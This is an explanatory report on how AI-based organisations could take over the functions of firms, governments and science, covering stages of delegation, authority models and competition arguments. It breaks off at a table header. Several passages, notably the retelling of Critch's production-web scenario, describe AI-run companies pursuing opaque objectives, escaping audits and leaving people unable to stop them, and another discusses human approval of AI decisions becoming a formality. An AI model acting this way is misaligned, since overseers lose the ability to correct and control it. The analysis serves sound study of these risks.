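# How AI-based organisations could take over functions of human institutions

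## What it means for an AI-based organisation to take over a function

An AI-based organisation, whoever owns it, is one in which trained AI systems make the working decisions and revise them based on results. Developers train a system by adjusting it on large numbers of examples or trial runs until its outputs score well, rather than writing its decision rules by hand. Many of these systems are AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through software, payments or messages, so they can place an order as well as advise on it. Companies, public offices and research groups already use them for parts of their work. Economists, lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers all have reason to ask whether organisations built on these systems could enter markets, governments and science, take over jobs that human institutions now do, and in time replace those institutions. These fields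 do not share a vocabulary, and the word "institution" causes the most confusion.

### Institutions and their functions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* notes that the term is unclear both in ordinary speech and among philosophers. It follows sociologists in using the term for complex social forms that reproduce themselves, such as governments, universities, hospitals, business corporations and legal systems. Economists often use the term more narrowly. In *Economic Performance through Time*, North (1993) defines institutions as the rules of the game, including both laws and habits, and organisations such as firms and political parties as the players. This report includes both rules and players, defining an institution as a lasting body or set of rules through which people get something done together, such as a firm, ministry, court or journal.

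The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an institution as a structure of roles "occupied by human persons". On a strict reading, a body with software in its roles would not be an institution and could never replace one. The definition above leaves open who fills the roles, so that it does not rule out replacement from the start. The same entry also distinguishes what makes up an institution from what keeps it in existence. The US Supreme Court, for example, consists of judges but continues to exist because citizens accept its authority. Software might do the judges' work and still lack that acceptance.

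A function is one job that an institution does, such as setting prices, deciding claims or certifying findings. *The Design of Financial Systems* (Merton and Bodie, 2004) is a good precedent for following functions, because it treats the functions of finance as fixed and explains the institutions that perform them. One of its examples is retirement income, which the retiree's family provides in some farming economies and the state, or a mix of state and private pension plans, provides in other countries. Functions also move between institutions within a single country. Once there was a liquid market in commercial paper (short-term company debt), money-market funds could compete with banks for household savings, and a national mortgage market let mutual funds and pension funds finance home loans that savings institutions used to finance. Banks still exist, so someone who checked only whether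 they had survived would have missed most of these changes.

A single institution can perform several functions. A scientific journal, for example, selects papers, certifies them through peer review (assessment by other specialists), archives them, and confers status on the researchers it publishes. *Decoupling the scholarly journal* (Priem and Hemminger, 2012) uses a standard list of four functions: archiving, registration (a time stamp that establishes who was first), dissemination and certification. It leaves out status, on the grounds that the reward itself comes from a researcher's peers, university or funder.

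These jobs can be separated, though the separation may not last. PLoS One, a large open-access journal, told its reviewers to judge only whether a paper's methods were sound. It gauged importance after publication by citations, bookmarks and similar counts, and referred authors who needed copyediting to 21 outside services. It published over 5,000 articles in 2010. Overlay journals went further and only certified papers, linking to each accepted one in a public repository. Of the six that Priem and Hemminger listed, five had returned to the ordinary bundled model by 2012. Nobody had established why, though Priem and Hemminger suspected that the available software suited traditional journals better.

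### Written procedure and trained rules

Most large organisations run on written procedure and staff. The sociologist Max Weber compared a fully developed bureaucracy to a machine, and *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) lists hierarchy, delegation, specification and impersonal procedure among its features. Together, these features let outsiders see how an office works and whether it carries out the law. People still do the thinking, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) illustrates with the US Social Security Administration. Rules structure the work there, officials make the decisions, and machines, from punch-card machines to computers, help them store and search information on a national scale.

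A company run by written procedures might have a rule that puts any supplier who delivers late three times in a year on a watch list. A clerk applies the rule, anybody can look it up, and it stays the same until a manager rewrites it. An AI-based organisation may have no such written rule. Instead, a system trained on years of past orders and their outcomes scores each supplier, and new results change how it scores suppliers afterwards. The rule is encoded in numerical weights that nobody wrote and nobody can read as a sentence. To change it, people have to change the data, the target or the instructions around the system. The target matters a great deal, because a system rewarded in training only for low prices will favour a cheap supplier who delivers late.

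The difference between organisations run by written procedures and those run by trained systems is one of degree. Procedure-run organisations also learn. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, compares a firm's routines to genes, because they store what the organisation knows and change under selection. North held that competition pushes organisations to learn to survive. But in procedure-run organisations, learning depends on people noticing something, arguing about it and rewriting the manual. Trained systems also usually run within some written limits, such as a spending cap. A benefits office whose computer applies a fixed formula falls outside the definition, because the formula does not change with results. So does a law firm whose staff use a chatbot for first drafts but make the decisions themselves.

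### Five stages of transfer

An AI-based organisation can also take over a function to different degrees. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a study of supply chains, describes decision-making authority as a continuum along which people and software share responsibility, with human oversight at some steps of a decision and not at others. This report divides that continuum into the five stages below, using its own scale rather than an established standard.

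| Stage | What marks it |
|---|---|
| 1. Assistance | AI prepares material; a person makes each decision |
| 2. Delegation with each case reviewed | AI makes a decision; a person checks it before it takes effect |
| 3. Delegation without case-by-case review | Decisions take effect unseen; people set limits and look at samples or totals |
| 4. Supply by a separate AI-based organisation | An outside AI-based organisation performs the function |
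| 5. Replacement | The human institution has gone, and AI-based organisations do its work |

A company that makes garden pumps might have eight buyers who order bearings, motors and boxes. At stage 1 the software collects and summarises quotes and drafts the order, but a buyer picks the supplier. At stage 2 the software also picks the supplier. A buyer sees an order for 4,000 bearings with the supplier, price and delivery date filled in, and it goes out when she approves it. At stage 3 the software sends such orders without anyone seeing them first, within a €20,000 ceiling and a list of barred suppliers set by the department. The three remaining buyers review monthly totals and unusual cases.

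At stage 4, the pump maker signs up with an outside purchasing service, whose trained systems choose suppliers and negotiate with them for hundreds of client firms. The company still has a head of purchasing, who can cancel the contract and take the work back. At stage 5, she and the last people who knew the suppliers have left, and the company no longer has a department that could take the work back.

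Stage 5 requires more than the loss of one function. Besides placing orders, purchasing departments also watch for fraud, manage the relationship with the only supplier of a vital part, and stop other managers from overspending. If people keep those jobs, the department survives in a smaller form even though software places every order.

The first three stages of the scale differ in how much human review remains, while stage 4 differs from them in who supplies the work. A company could hire the outside service and still have a buyer approve each order, which would leave people with more control at stage 4 than at stage 3. A function also doesn't have to pass through the stages in order. *The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) does describe a typical progression in customer service, in which software first drafts replies, then handles whole categories of enquiry, and eventually some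 firms may cut entire tiers of staff, with efficiency as the reason at every step. However, this description doesn't show how many firms have followed that path.

### The inner route and the outer route

Up to stage 3, the pump maker followed the inner route, in which an existing institution hands over its tasks one by one and keeps its name. The purchasing service followed the outer route, in which a new AI-based organisation sets up alongside the old institution and competes for the function.

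AI developers have themselves gone some way along the inner route. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) divides the delegation of AI research to AI agents into execution, review and decision-making. Companies have delegated execution the most. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase as of November 2026. Review is the next most delegated. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week as possibly harmful, and staff read about 50 of them. Decision-making is the least delegated, and people still set the higher-level directions and make the most important go/no-go decisions. The paper was written to persuade governments to demand more disclosure, and its figures come from what companies chose to publish, each using its own metrics, so comparisons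 between companies are unreliable. Comparing functions within one company is still useful. Anthropic appears to be at stage 3 for monitoring its agents but at stage 1 for deciding whether to release a model, a difference that a single figure for the company's automation would hide.

Little outside the institution has to change on the inner route. The institution keeps its licence, customers and letterhead, and a bearings supplier could not tell whether the pump maker was at stage 2 or stage 3. A newcomer on the outer route has to win customers, money and permission publicly. *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities* (Lovén, 2026) describes such a contest in science, where AI now competes with journals, universities and funders in their role of producing trusted judgement. The outer route is nearly closed for some public functions. Nobody can open a rival tax office, so AI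 can take over a tax office's work only if the office hands it over or the legislature changes the law. For private business, much depends on company law, including whether it provides a legal form for a firm without human managers.

### Who signs and who decides

Suppose the pump maker stays at stage 2 and the head of purchasing signs every order the software proposes. She has formal authority, the legal right to decide. Whether she also has effective control, meaning that she actually determines what the company buys, depends on what she can find out before she signs. Aghion and Tirole (1997) built the standard economic model of this difference in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, where they call effective control "real authority".

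In the model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, and learning costs both of them effort. A superior who has learned the answer picks her own favourite. If only the subordinate has learned it, she approves his proposal, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. His proposal therefore settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Before the cost of her effort, the superior can expect

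*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project and *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that profit she gets on average when the subordinate's favourite goes ahead.

The numbers in this pump maker example are invented. Orders come so fast that the head of purchasing can look properly into only one in twenty (*E* = 0.05). The software finds a workable supplier 95% of the time (*e* = 0.95), and its choice is worth on average 80% of the best one (*α* = 0.8). Out of 100 purchases, the software settles about 90, she settles five, and about five fall through, but she signs every order that goes out.

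Her gain from knowing the answer herself, instead of relying on the software, is (1 − *e* × *α*) × *B* on each order, or 0.24*B* with these numbers. If *e* and *α* both rise to 0.99, the gain falls to about 0.02*B*, and she has good reason to check far less unless checking also becomes easier. People therefore lose effective control fastest where the software works well. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, and software that produces thousands of proposals can create both.

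Aghion and Tirole's model needs one adjustment for machines. Their subordinate has a career and prefers easy work, but for software *α* has to stand for the gap between what training rewarded and what the company wants. Managers can also lose control without being overloaded. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep formal sign-off. For example, if software drops fifty-seven of sixty suppliers and a buyer chooses freely among the remaining three, the buyer has already lost much of the decision at stage 1.

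*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats a person's approval as substantive only when they can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the person who signs may take the blame for an outcome they could not control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that reviewers need competence and time. An auditor can check for most of this by looking at the minutes spent per case, how often the reviewer refuses, and what happens after a refusal. A low refusal rate proves nothing by itself, since good proposals deserve approval. Senior staff at AI developers keep the most important decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues also quote a warning from within the industry that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". The gradual disempowerment thesis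 extends this concern from single offices to whole societies.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Hardly any source covers both who has the right to decide and who actually determines the decision. Theory and economic models show what would follow from certain assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold. Tests and field trials, in which researchers or companies let AI agents run a simulated business or a small real one, show what a particular system managed to do under particular conditions. Their results date quickly, and running a shop for a few weeks does not show how the same system would cope with a lawsuit or a recession. Surveys and company data cover many organisations, but respondents differ in what they count as using AI, and companies choose what to publish. Government case records, such as judgments, audits and inquiries, are the best source on who really decided.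 However, they over-represent failures, because governments rarely hold inquiries into systems that worked, and cases about fixed formulas are only an indirect guide to trained systems. Trials of AI systems that do research can show that a system produced a finding specialists accept, but it is harder to test whether science could rely on such systems to certify findings. Legal analysis can establish who may hold formal authority, but finding out who has effective control requires examining each case.

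## Whether competition would favour AI-based organisations

A board or legislature can decide to hand a function to AI. Functions could also move to AI without that decision, if organisations that rely on AI grow at the expense of those that do not. The argument that this will happen is based on competition for customers, money and staff. An organisation that replaces slow or costly human steps with AI can charge less or deliver sooner, so it grows, and its rivals have to follow or shrink. Each move makes sense to the people who make it, so an economy of AI-based organisations could emerge without anyone intending it.

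Harré expresses the growth step with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how selection changes the average of a trait. He applies it to the performance of firms, but it works for any trait that people can measure, such as the share of a firm's working decisions that AI makes. If no firm changes its own ways, the equation reduces to

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ average *w*

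where *z* is the trait, *w* is the factor by which a firm grows, and the covariance, Cov, measures how far the two rise and fall together. Take two pump makers of equal size. AI makes 20% of the decisions in one and 60% in the other, an average of 40%. Over a year the more automated firm grows by 20% and the other stays the same size. The covariance is 2 percentage points and the average growth factor is 1.1, so the average, weighted by size, rises by about 1.8 points, although neither firm works any differently.

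Harré's full equation has further terms for changes inside firms, such as when a department that performs well gains influence. He also notes that organisations pick up practices from one another, which is how rivals would come to automate too. But a covariance between automation and growth doesn't show that automation caused the growth. The automated pump maker, for example, may have grown because it had a richer owner.

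### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch presents the argument as a story. It begins with software that analyses a company's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can also direct their staff for them and even settle some conflicts. Each company has a sensible reason to buy it, whether for these benefits or to keep up with a competitor that already has it. Soon the software does management jobs in nearly every industry, sometimes including the chief executive's.

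In Critch's scenario, the most automated companies close deals fastest, so they do more and more business with one another. Companies in materials, property, construction and utilities, and factories that can make almost anything, form a network that Critch calls the production web. Each company follows ordinary good purchasing practice by picking the quickest supplier, and together they build an economy that can run without any outside company. One of them adds software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their workers and given them generous retirement packages.

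Human-run banks now delay every deal, so the companies switch to digital currencies. This saves time, but auditors lose the records they need to check the companies. Directors can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. The courts offer little help, because competition law focuses on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting cheap goods. By the time people agree that something has gone wrong, they depend on the companies too heavily to stop them. The story ends in human extinction, but that outcome depends on further assumptions about what the companies do with their power.

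Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate themselves, so payments stay with the banks (the inner route) instead of leaving them (the outer route). The production web still forms in both. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that recovers from interruptions and does not depend on who carries out which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant, which still arrives even though somebody wanders off and catches up, and different people take the lead. In the version with automated banks, governments try to intervene by demanding detailed reports. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their rules too or lose importance.

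An example with invented numbers shows how two rival companies can each decide sensibly and both end up worse off. Each chooses whether its directors review the software's big decisions before they take effect. If both keep the review, each company is worth 10 to its owners. If only one drops it, that company wins orders by answering faster and is worth 12, while the other falls to 4. If both drop it, neither is faster, and weaker control leaves each worth 7. Whatever its rival does, a company gains by dropping the review, so both drop it and end up worth 7 instead of 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma would disappear if speed mattered less. For example, if a company that dropped its review alone were worth only 9, neither would have a reason to drop it first.

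The story is weaker on why the companies stop benefiting people. Competition pushes firms to produce efficiently, but it does not determine who gets the proceeds. A fully automated company that obeyed its shareholders could win every contract and still pay them dividends. Critch assumes that the companies' real objectives are opaque products of training, tuned to whatever made businesses productive when the software was new. Competition alone could therefore produce the web, but the bad ending also requires either software whose objectives differ from its owners' or owners who give up control to keep pace. Critch gives no probabilities, and the story could overstate competitive pressure even though it is easy to picture.

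### What a fully automated firm could do better

Critch largely takes it for granted that automated companies would outperform other companies. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives reasons to expect this in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a firm in which AI systems do all the work and all the managing, and can do nearly anything a person can. He is 25% sure that his description is roughly right.

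Patel starts from the fact that AI managers can be copied. A company can't copy an excellent human manager, but Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copying also spreads the cost of training. If training a good AI purchasing manager costs €50 million (an invented figure), the training cost per copy is €5 million for ten copies and €5,000 for 10,000, plus the computing each copy uses. This is worth the money only if the system manages well in departments that differ from those in its training, and if the company is short of good management. A pump maker that lacks foundry capacity gains little from a thousand more managers. Some roles would still be expensive. Patel thinks it could be worth spending $100 billion a year to run the central system that sets Google's strategy.

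Patel also expects the central system to absorb what every copy learns, much as Tesla's driving software learns from millions of drivers. At present, when a buyer in Lyon discovers that a supplier inflates its quotes, her colleagues in Leeds may never hear of it. Patel suggests that copies could pool such lessons by circulating written summaries, as offices already do, by exchanging internal representations, or by editing a system's weights directly. The last two methods would have to add a lesson without damaging older skills, and the lesson would have to hold in other places too. The company must also be free to use what the system learns. A purchasing service could break its contract with one client by using that client's confidential prices for another.

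Patel expects internal delay nearly to vanish once copies of one AI system can pass information to each other without loss. How much this helps a firm depends on what else the customer is waiting for. Suppose a pump takes 40 days from order to delivery, with 10 days for internal approvals and 30 for casting, testing and shipping. Eliminating the approval time would cut the wait by a quarter. Any further reduction would have to come from the other 30 days, which may depend on a foundry or a safety inspector. In the production web, suppliers automate as well, so firms gain more from speed as more companies join, and a firm that automates early, while its partners are still slow, would gain the least.

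Finally, an automated firm could keep its know-how when staff leave. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, Patel argues that excellent companies do not clone themselves and take over every market because they consist of people, who cannot be copied. An automated firm could start a new branch with all the know-how of the old one. This matters for the selection argument because selection can only build on strengths that organisations pass on. But the know-how has to be in the system, and some of it lies in a machinist's manual skill or a customer's trust in one salesperson. The firm also has to own the know-how. If the pump maker rents its software from an AI developer, the developer can withdraw it or rent the same skills to every competitor. Patel accepts that once labour is easy to copy, a firm's advantage lies in the models and data that others cannot get.

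### Shared errors and conflicting targets

Copying a good AI manager also copies its blind spots. Suppose three checkers each overlook a certain kind of faulty order one time in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If they are identical copies with the same information, all three miss it one time in ten, and the second and third checks add nothing. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that such a failure is hard to spot because systems that make the same mistake appear to agree. Human managers share mistakes too, and different instructions would make copies differ somewhat, so the true figure probably lies in between. The danger extends beyond one company if most companies in a market rent the same few systems.

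Patel claims that copies would also end the principal–agent problem inside the firm, the difficulty of relying on people who have aims of their own. That seems too strong, because two copies with the same weights can still have different targets. A copy scored on purchase prices will buy cheap bearings, leaving the copy responsible for maintenance to deal with the breakdowns. Harré calls the task of getting both people and software to serve the organisation the agential-alignment problem. He observes that competition within a group can favour selfish strategies even while competition between groups favours cooperation. Patel suggests that a firm might give more money and computing to the departments that perform best, but if it measures performance by what departments report, it may favour systems that are good at reporting.

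Patel expects problems between owners and managers to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the company while shareholders would know as little as they do now. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, real authority would pass to the managers. Profit and loss would remain as an outside check that is slow but hard to manipulate. Easier internal coordination should make firms larger, but Patel doubts that one firm would take over the whole economy, because the bigger a company is, the more easily its internal plans drift away from what customers want.

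### Preferences and rules

Owners and customers may prefer firms run by people, but how much this protects those firms from automated rivals depends on who pays for the preference. A family that owns a pump maker outright can accept a lower profit to keep its staff, as long as the business does not run at a loss, whereas a company with thin margins and impatient shareholders cannot. If an automated rival sells the same pump for €180 instead of €200, customers will stay only if buying from the human firm is worth more than €20 a pump to them, and most buyers of industrial pumps are companies watching their own costs. The preference matters more where the person is part of what people are paying for, as with a therapist or a priest.

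Regulators can go further and change what competition rewards. If the law requires a loan officer to approve every loan, the time this takes doesn't put a bank at a disadvantage to others under the same law, though it may put it at a disadvantage to lenders abroad. Critch favours reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level, but admits that nobody has yet worked out what that level is in any given industry. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped him develop the idea, commented (as tkgilbert) that he recommends looking at the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, regulation and unions, rather than at what particular firms do. On that view, the same software could affect two industries quite differently.

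### The case for slow diffusion

Even a real advantage may take a long time to spread. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the main case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because new methods, useful applications and widespread adoption each arrive on their own timescale. According to their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), developers have to turn a capability into a product, users have to learn it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. The last step is the least predictable because it often requires many parties to act together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

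These limits lie outside the software, so better software does not remove them. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. They also say that earlier technologies have already sped up the easy parts of most workflows, and that the remaining bottlenecks often come from regulation. If they are right, a firm that buys AI tools may wait years for the advantage that the selection argument depends on. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan cites the electrification of factories as a precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric one until they rearranged the factory floor around many small motors. But a company that builds a new factory does not have to rearrange an old one, so slow reorganisation holds back the inner route much more than the outer one.

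The main reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had reviewed about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about individuals, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which missed two thirds of cases in practice. The AI Futures Project answers that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones set the pace. It adds that people adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions, citing one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

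Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures count access as use. Almost a year after OpenAI added its slower "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. In American Medical Association surveys, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. All these numbers date from 2025 or earlier, and they measure different things. They matter less for the transfer of functions than either side suggests, because even if many doctors ask ChatGPT for a second opinion, they are still at stage 1 as long as they make the decision themselves.

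The point about aggressive adopters is the better one, but its strength depends on whether they can take customers from cautious competitors. A hospital that refuses an AI diagnostic tool will probably keep most of its patients, but a software company that takes three times as long as its rivals may lose its clients. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's guide partly supports the selection argument. They write that competition in legal services is so strong that productivity gains feed an arms race. If AI lets one side in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, the other side has to respond in kind, and both firms end up using AI whether or not justice improves.

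A disagreement about recursive self-improvement underlies this. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then improve the next ones even faster. The AI Futures Project expects such a loop to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems capable enough to get round the obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. It expects AI developers to move first because they face little regulation and know the tools best. Developers have already delegated much of their own coding to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a better design cannot remove a bottleneck outside the system. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if the loop begins.

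### Where organisations can fail

Selection requires organisations that differ, pass on what made them succeed, and can fail. Markets that newcomers can enter and leave cheaply, which economists call contestable, come closest to meeting all three conditions. Software development, online retail and freight booking are fairly contestable. An AI-based purchasing service with few employees can undercut a human-run one, others can copy its methods, and its slower rivals can go bankrupt. In such markets, the argument that selection favours AI-based organisations is strong wherever the software can do the work. The outcome is harder to predict in banking and health care, because newcomers need a licence, which may require people in certain roles.

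The argument is weak for legal monopolies. Taxpayers can't switch to a faster tax office when theirs takes a year to answer an appeal, and the office gets its budget from the legislature. Countries do compete, as in Critch's story, but there are only about 200 of them, they seldom disappear, and voters throw out governments for many reasons. National academies are also sheltered from competition because they depend on endowments, grants and their members' prestige. Journals are more exposed because authors can send their papers elsewhere.

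Speed is also a poor measure of some public functions. For example, a hearing slows down a benefits decision, but holding one is part of the benefits office's job. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to visions of AI dissolving the dross of human institutions and leaving only progress.

Ministries can still adopt AI without pressure from competitors. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, presumably because it made their work easier. Officials could then gradually delegate more of their work to AI out of habit.

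## Which functions economics predicts would move first

Competition and habit may both push work towards AI, but some functions will move sooner than others. A pump maker could hand over its invoice queries years before its safety tests. Economists predict the order by comparing the cost of having people do a job with the cost of having AI do it, counting mistakes as well as labour. This comparison builds on the older question of why firms do so much of their work themselves.

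### Why firms exist

A company could in principle hire outsiders for every task, but the economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies don't do this because using the market has costs of its own. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues say these transaction costs include learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance. A company keeps a job in-house when these costs exceed what an outside specialist would save it.

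Much of this work takes people's time, and AI agents could do it for very little money. Suppose the pump maker spends €30 on processing each purchase order, while an outside service charges €22 (all figures are invented). Finding the service, agreeing terms and checking its work adds €12 an order, so outsourcing would cost €34 in total and the company keeps the work in-house. If agents cut the €12 to €3, the total falls to €25 and the company outsources the work. If the outside service is AI-based, the function is then at stage 4.

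Agents could also keep work inside firms. Hadfield and Koh (2025), like Patel, argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that easier internal coordination could make firms larger. If agents cut the pump maker's own processing cost to €20, the job stays in-house, at stage 3. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly shift an economy from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across many industries. With cheap agents, a function could therefore end up either in a market or inside a giant company, but software does the routine work in both cases.

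Transaction costs will not necessarily fall, either. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents can write job applications for almost nothing and flood employers with them, so employers then spend more on screening.

### A condition for transfer

Whoever supplies the function, moving a case from people to AI saves money when

*c_A* + *r* × *v* + *e_A* × *L* < *c_H* + *e_H* × *L*

The left side is the full cost of a case that AI handles, and the right side is the full cost of a case that people handle. The table defines the terms and gives invented values for two functions.

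| Term | Meaning | Invoice query | Safety licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c_A* | Cost of handling a case with AI | €0.50 | €5 |
| *r* | Share of AI-handled cases that a person reviews | 0.1 | 1 |
| *v* | Cost of one review | €6 | €250 |
| *e_A* | AI error rate that remains after review | 2% | 1.5% |
| *c_H* | Cost of handling a case with people | €12 | €400 |
| *e_H* | Error rate when people handle the case | 1% | 1% |
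| *L* | Average loss from one error | €50 | €100,000 |

For the invoice query, AI costs 0.5 + 0.1 × 6 + 0.02 × 50 = €2.10, and people cost 12 + 0.01 × 50 = €12.50. The function moves to AI even though AI makes twice as many mistakes, because each mistake costs only €50. For the safety licence, AI costs 5 + 250 + 0.015 × 100,000 = €1,755, and people cost 400 + 0.01 × 100,000 = €1,400. The licence stays with people until the AI error rate after review falls below about 1.15%.

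The same numbers can be used to estimate how much review to keep. Checking a licence costs €250, which is worth paying if it lowers the error rate by more than a quarter of a percentage point. Checking every invoice answer would pay for itself only if it prevented mistakes in 12% of cases, and AI gets only about 2% wrong. Cost pressure would therefore move invoice queries to stage 3, while licensing, if it moved at all, would probably stop at stage 2.

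Review doesn't always reduce *e_A*. Hadfield and Koh cite a fact-checking experiment in which full delegation to AI did better than people and AI working together. A decision-maker counts only the part of *L* that it has to bear. If the licensing office bore a tenth of the damage from a bad licence, it would compare €405 for AI with €500 for people and give the work to AI, even though the public would lose. Liability rules determine how much of the damage the office bears.

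Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, derive a condition of the same form for an organisation with several layers of management. AI replaces a person only if its cost, plus a penalty for the risk of errors, legal exposure and damage to reputation, is lower than the person's cost. Replacing senior people would save the most, but their decisions also carry the greatest risk. Suppose that replacing a chief executive would save €500,000 a year with a 5% chance of doing so safely, a department head €120,000 with a 60% chance, and a clerk €40,000 with an 80% chance. The expected savings are then €25,000, €72,000 and €32,000, so the department head is the most exposed, though with other numbers it could be the clerk.

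Banerjee and Singh also predict abrupt change, because in their model the whole task goes to whichever option is cheaper. They accept that other cost functions would make the shift gradual, and they don't test any of this on data. They find that expensive experts can be more exposed than cheaper staff, but they compare both with the same AI system at the same price, so the finding matters only where that system can do the expert's job.

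### Bottlenecks

As with the pump that took 40 days to deliver, a function can run only as fast as its remaining slow steps allow. If steps that take up a share *p* of the original time become *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

times faster. Take a licence that needs 40 days of paperwork and 10 days of inspection, so that *p* is 0.8. If the paperwork becomes ten times faster, the process runs about 3.6 times faster. If the paperwork becomes instant, the licence still takes 10 days, so the process runs at most five times faster. Applicants may not get even that, because quicker paperwork could attract more applications and lengthen the queue for inspectors.

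Weak-link models apply the same reasoning to a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that more of one task is a poor substitute for another. In their notation the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, is below one. If *σ* is 0.5 and there are two equally important tasks, total output is

*Y* = 1 ÷ (1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂)

where *Y*₁ and *Y*₂ are the amounts of each task. With 100 units of each, output is 50. Ten times as much of the first task raises output only to 91, and an unlimited amount raises it to 100.

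Jones and Tonetti then fit their model to US data. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with machines improving at their historical rate. Improving machines on the same tasks soon adds little, because the tasks that people still do limit output. If the historical pattern continues, the model predicts that economic growth will speed up but reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model predicts that growth will explode around 2060, once the last tasks limiting output have been automated. The figures are preliminary and depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a heroic measurement, in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks industries had automated in each year.

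Other economists think bottlenecks could end sooner, and the dispute is mainly about how quickly the last human tasks will disappear. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still explode if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds the same dependence on speed in AI research. If the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly, those tasks make up more and more of the cost of research and eventually determine how fast it advances.

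These models describe growth and have little direct bearing on institutions, but they suggest that a licensing office could shrink until only its inspectors remain and stay that way for a long time. As inspection takes up more of the office's budget, however, the incentive to automate it grows.

### Chains of steps

The transfer condition and the growth models treat tasks as separate. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) studies what changes when AI does several neighbouring steps and a person checks only the final result. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does the analysis and the draft together, the scientist checks one output instead of two.

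In an example with invented numbers, a scientist takes 10 minutes to check an AI output and reruns the AI until the output passes. AI drafts a good report 90% of the time, so that step takes her an average of 10 ÷ 0.9, or about 11 minutes. AI gets the analysis right 80% of the time, so checking it would take 12.5 minutes. She can do the analysis herself in 8, so on its own it should stay with her. But her analysis plus the AI's draft takes about 19 minutes. If AI does both steps and she checks only the final output, the total is 10 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8), or about 14 minutes, so the analysis should move to AI as well.

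This works only if the final check reveals earlier mistakes. A well-written report based on the wrong data may pass, and then the time saved on checking leads to a higher *e_A* later.

Demirer and colleagues compared their model with task descriptions for US occupations, documented business processes and data on how people use Anthropic's AI. Steps that AI performs cluster together, and AI is more likely to perform similar steps in workflows where it also performs the neighbouring ones. AI performs fewer of the steps suited to it when they are scattered through a workflow. A language model supplied the order of the tasks for the occupations, but the pattern also appears in processes that practitioners had put in order. These correlations are consistent with the chain explanation but don't prove it.

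Chains also make progress uneven. Improvements in AI may change almost nothing until a system is reliable enough to handle a longer chain, and then several steps move to AI at once. A function that AI has been unable to take over for years could therefore still move with the next improvement.

### The expected order

Four features of a function most affect its place in the order: the cost of verifying the work, the loss from an error, whether someone must be physically present, and whether a person must be accountable. The ranking below is inferred from the models, not measured.

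| Order | Example | Cost of verifying | Loss per error | Physical presence | Accountable person |
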